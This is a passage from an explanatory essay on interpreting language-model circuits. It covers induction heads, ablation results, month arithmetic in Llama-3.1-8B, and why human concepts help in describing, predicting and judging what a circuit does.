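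That information could still be the copy of the previous word, which induction heads need. The same post tested this by removing the directions together with two of the heads that copy previous words, which did more damage than either change alone. But many other heads also copy previous words. When jackransome ablated 32 of them, the score fell to 28%, and also removing the directions lowered it to 20%. Chance was about 19%, so the score had little room to fall. The experiment shows that the directions matter, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as a map.

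The grid and the circle of months are real patterns in a model's activity, but they suggest the wrong procedure. In both cases, the better-supported explanation uses only matches, positions and quantities, and an analyst could have found it by ablation and patching. Concept heads, by contrast, have simple wiring, but the information passing through them is hard to describe without human concepts.

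### Describing, predicting and judging

Reading a circuit can mean describing how it works, predicting what it will output, or judging whether that output matters to people. These tasks require different amounts of knowledge about human concepts.

An analyst can describe any circuit in some form, since its weights and activations are numbers, but the description may be too long to be useful.

Analysts can test their understanding of a circuit by predicting the model's output from their description of the circuit, without running the model. For an induction head, the description covers even tokens that the analyst has never tried. For month arithmetic, the description needs a table for converting between months and numbers, and it also has to account for the model's mistakes. Adding and then taking the remainder after dividing by 12 always gives the right month, but Llama-3.1-8B got 35% of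 the questions wrong with additions of up to 24 months.

For a concept head, someone who knows what "child" means can guess which word the model will produce in an untested language, while an analyst without human concepts would have to measure each new case. Human concepts are useful here because a few words can summarize a very long table of cases and also cover new ones.

Mathematics helps least with the third task. The analyst could notice some errors, for example if a sum of 30 led to a different month from a sum of 6 or 18. But the analyst couldn't detect an error that the model made consistently, such as always placing Easter in October, because nothing inside the model would contradict it.

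The analyst also could not tell which errors are serious. When Feucht and colleagues reworded the months question to ask when a pregnant woman would give birth, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. The analyst could measure that drop and trace the activity behind it, but would have no reason to think that a wrong answer about a birth matters more than a wrong answer in a quiz.
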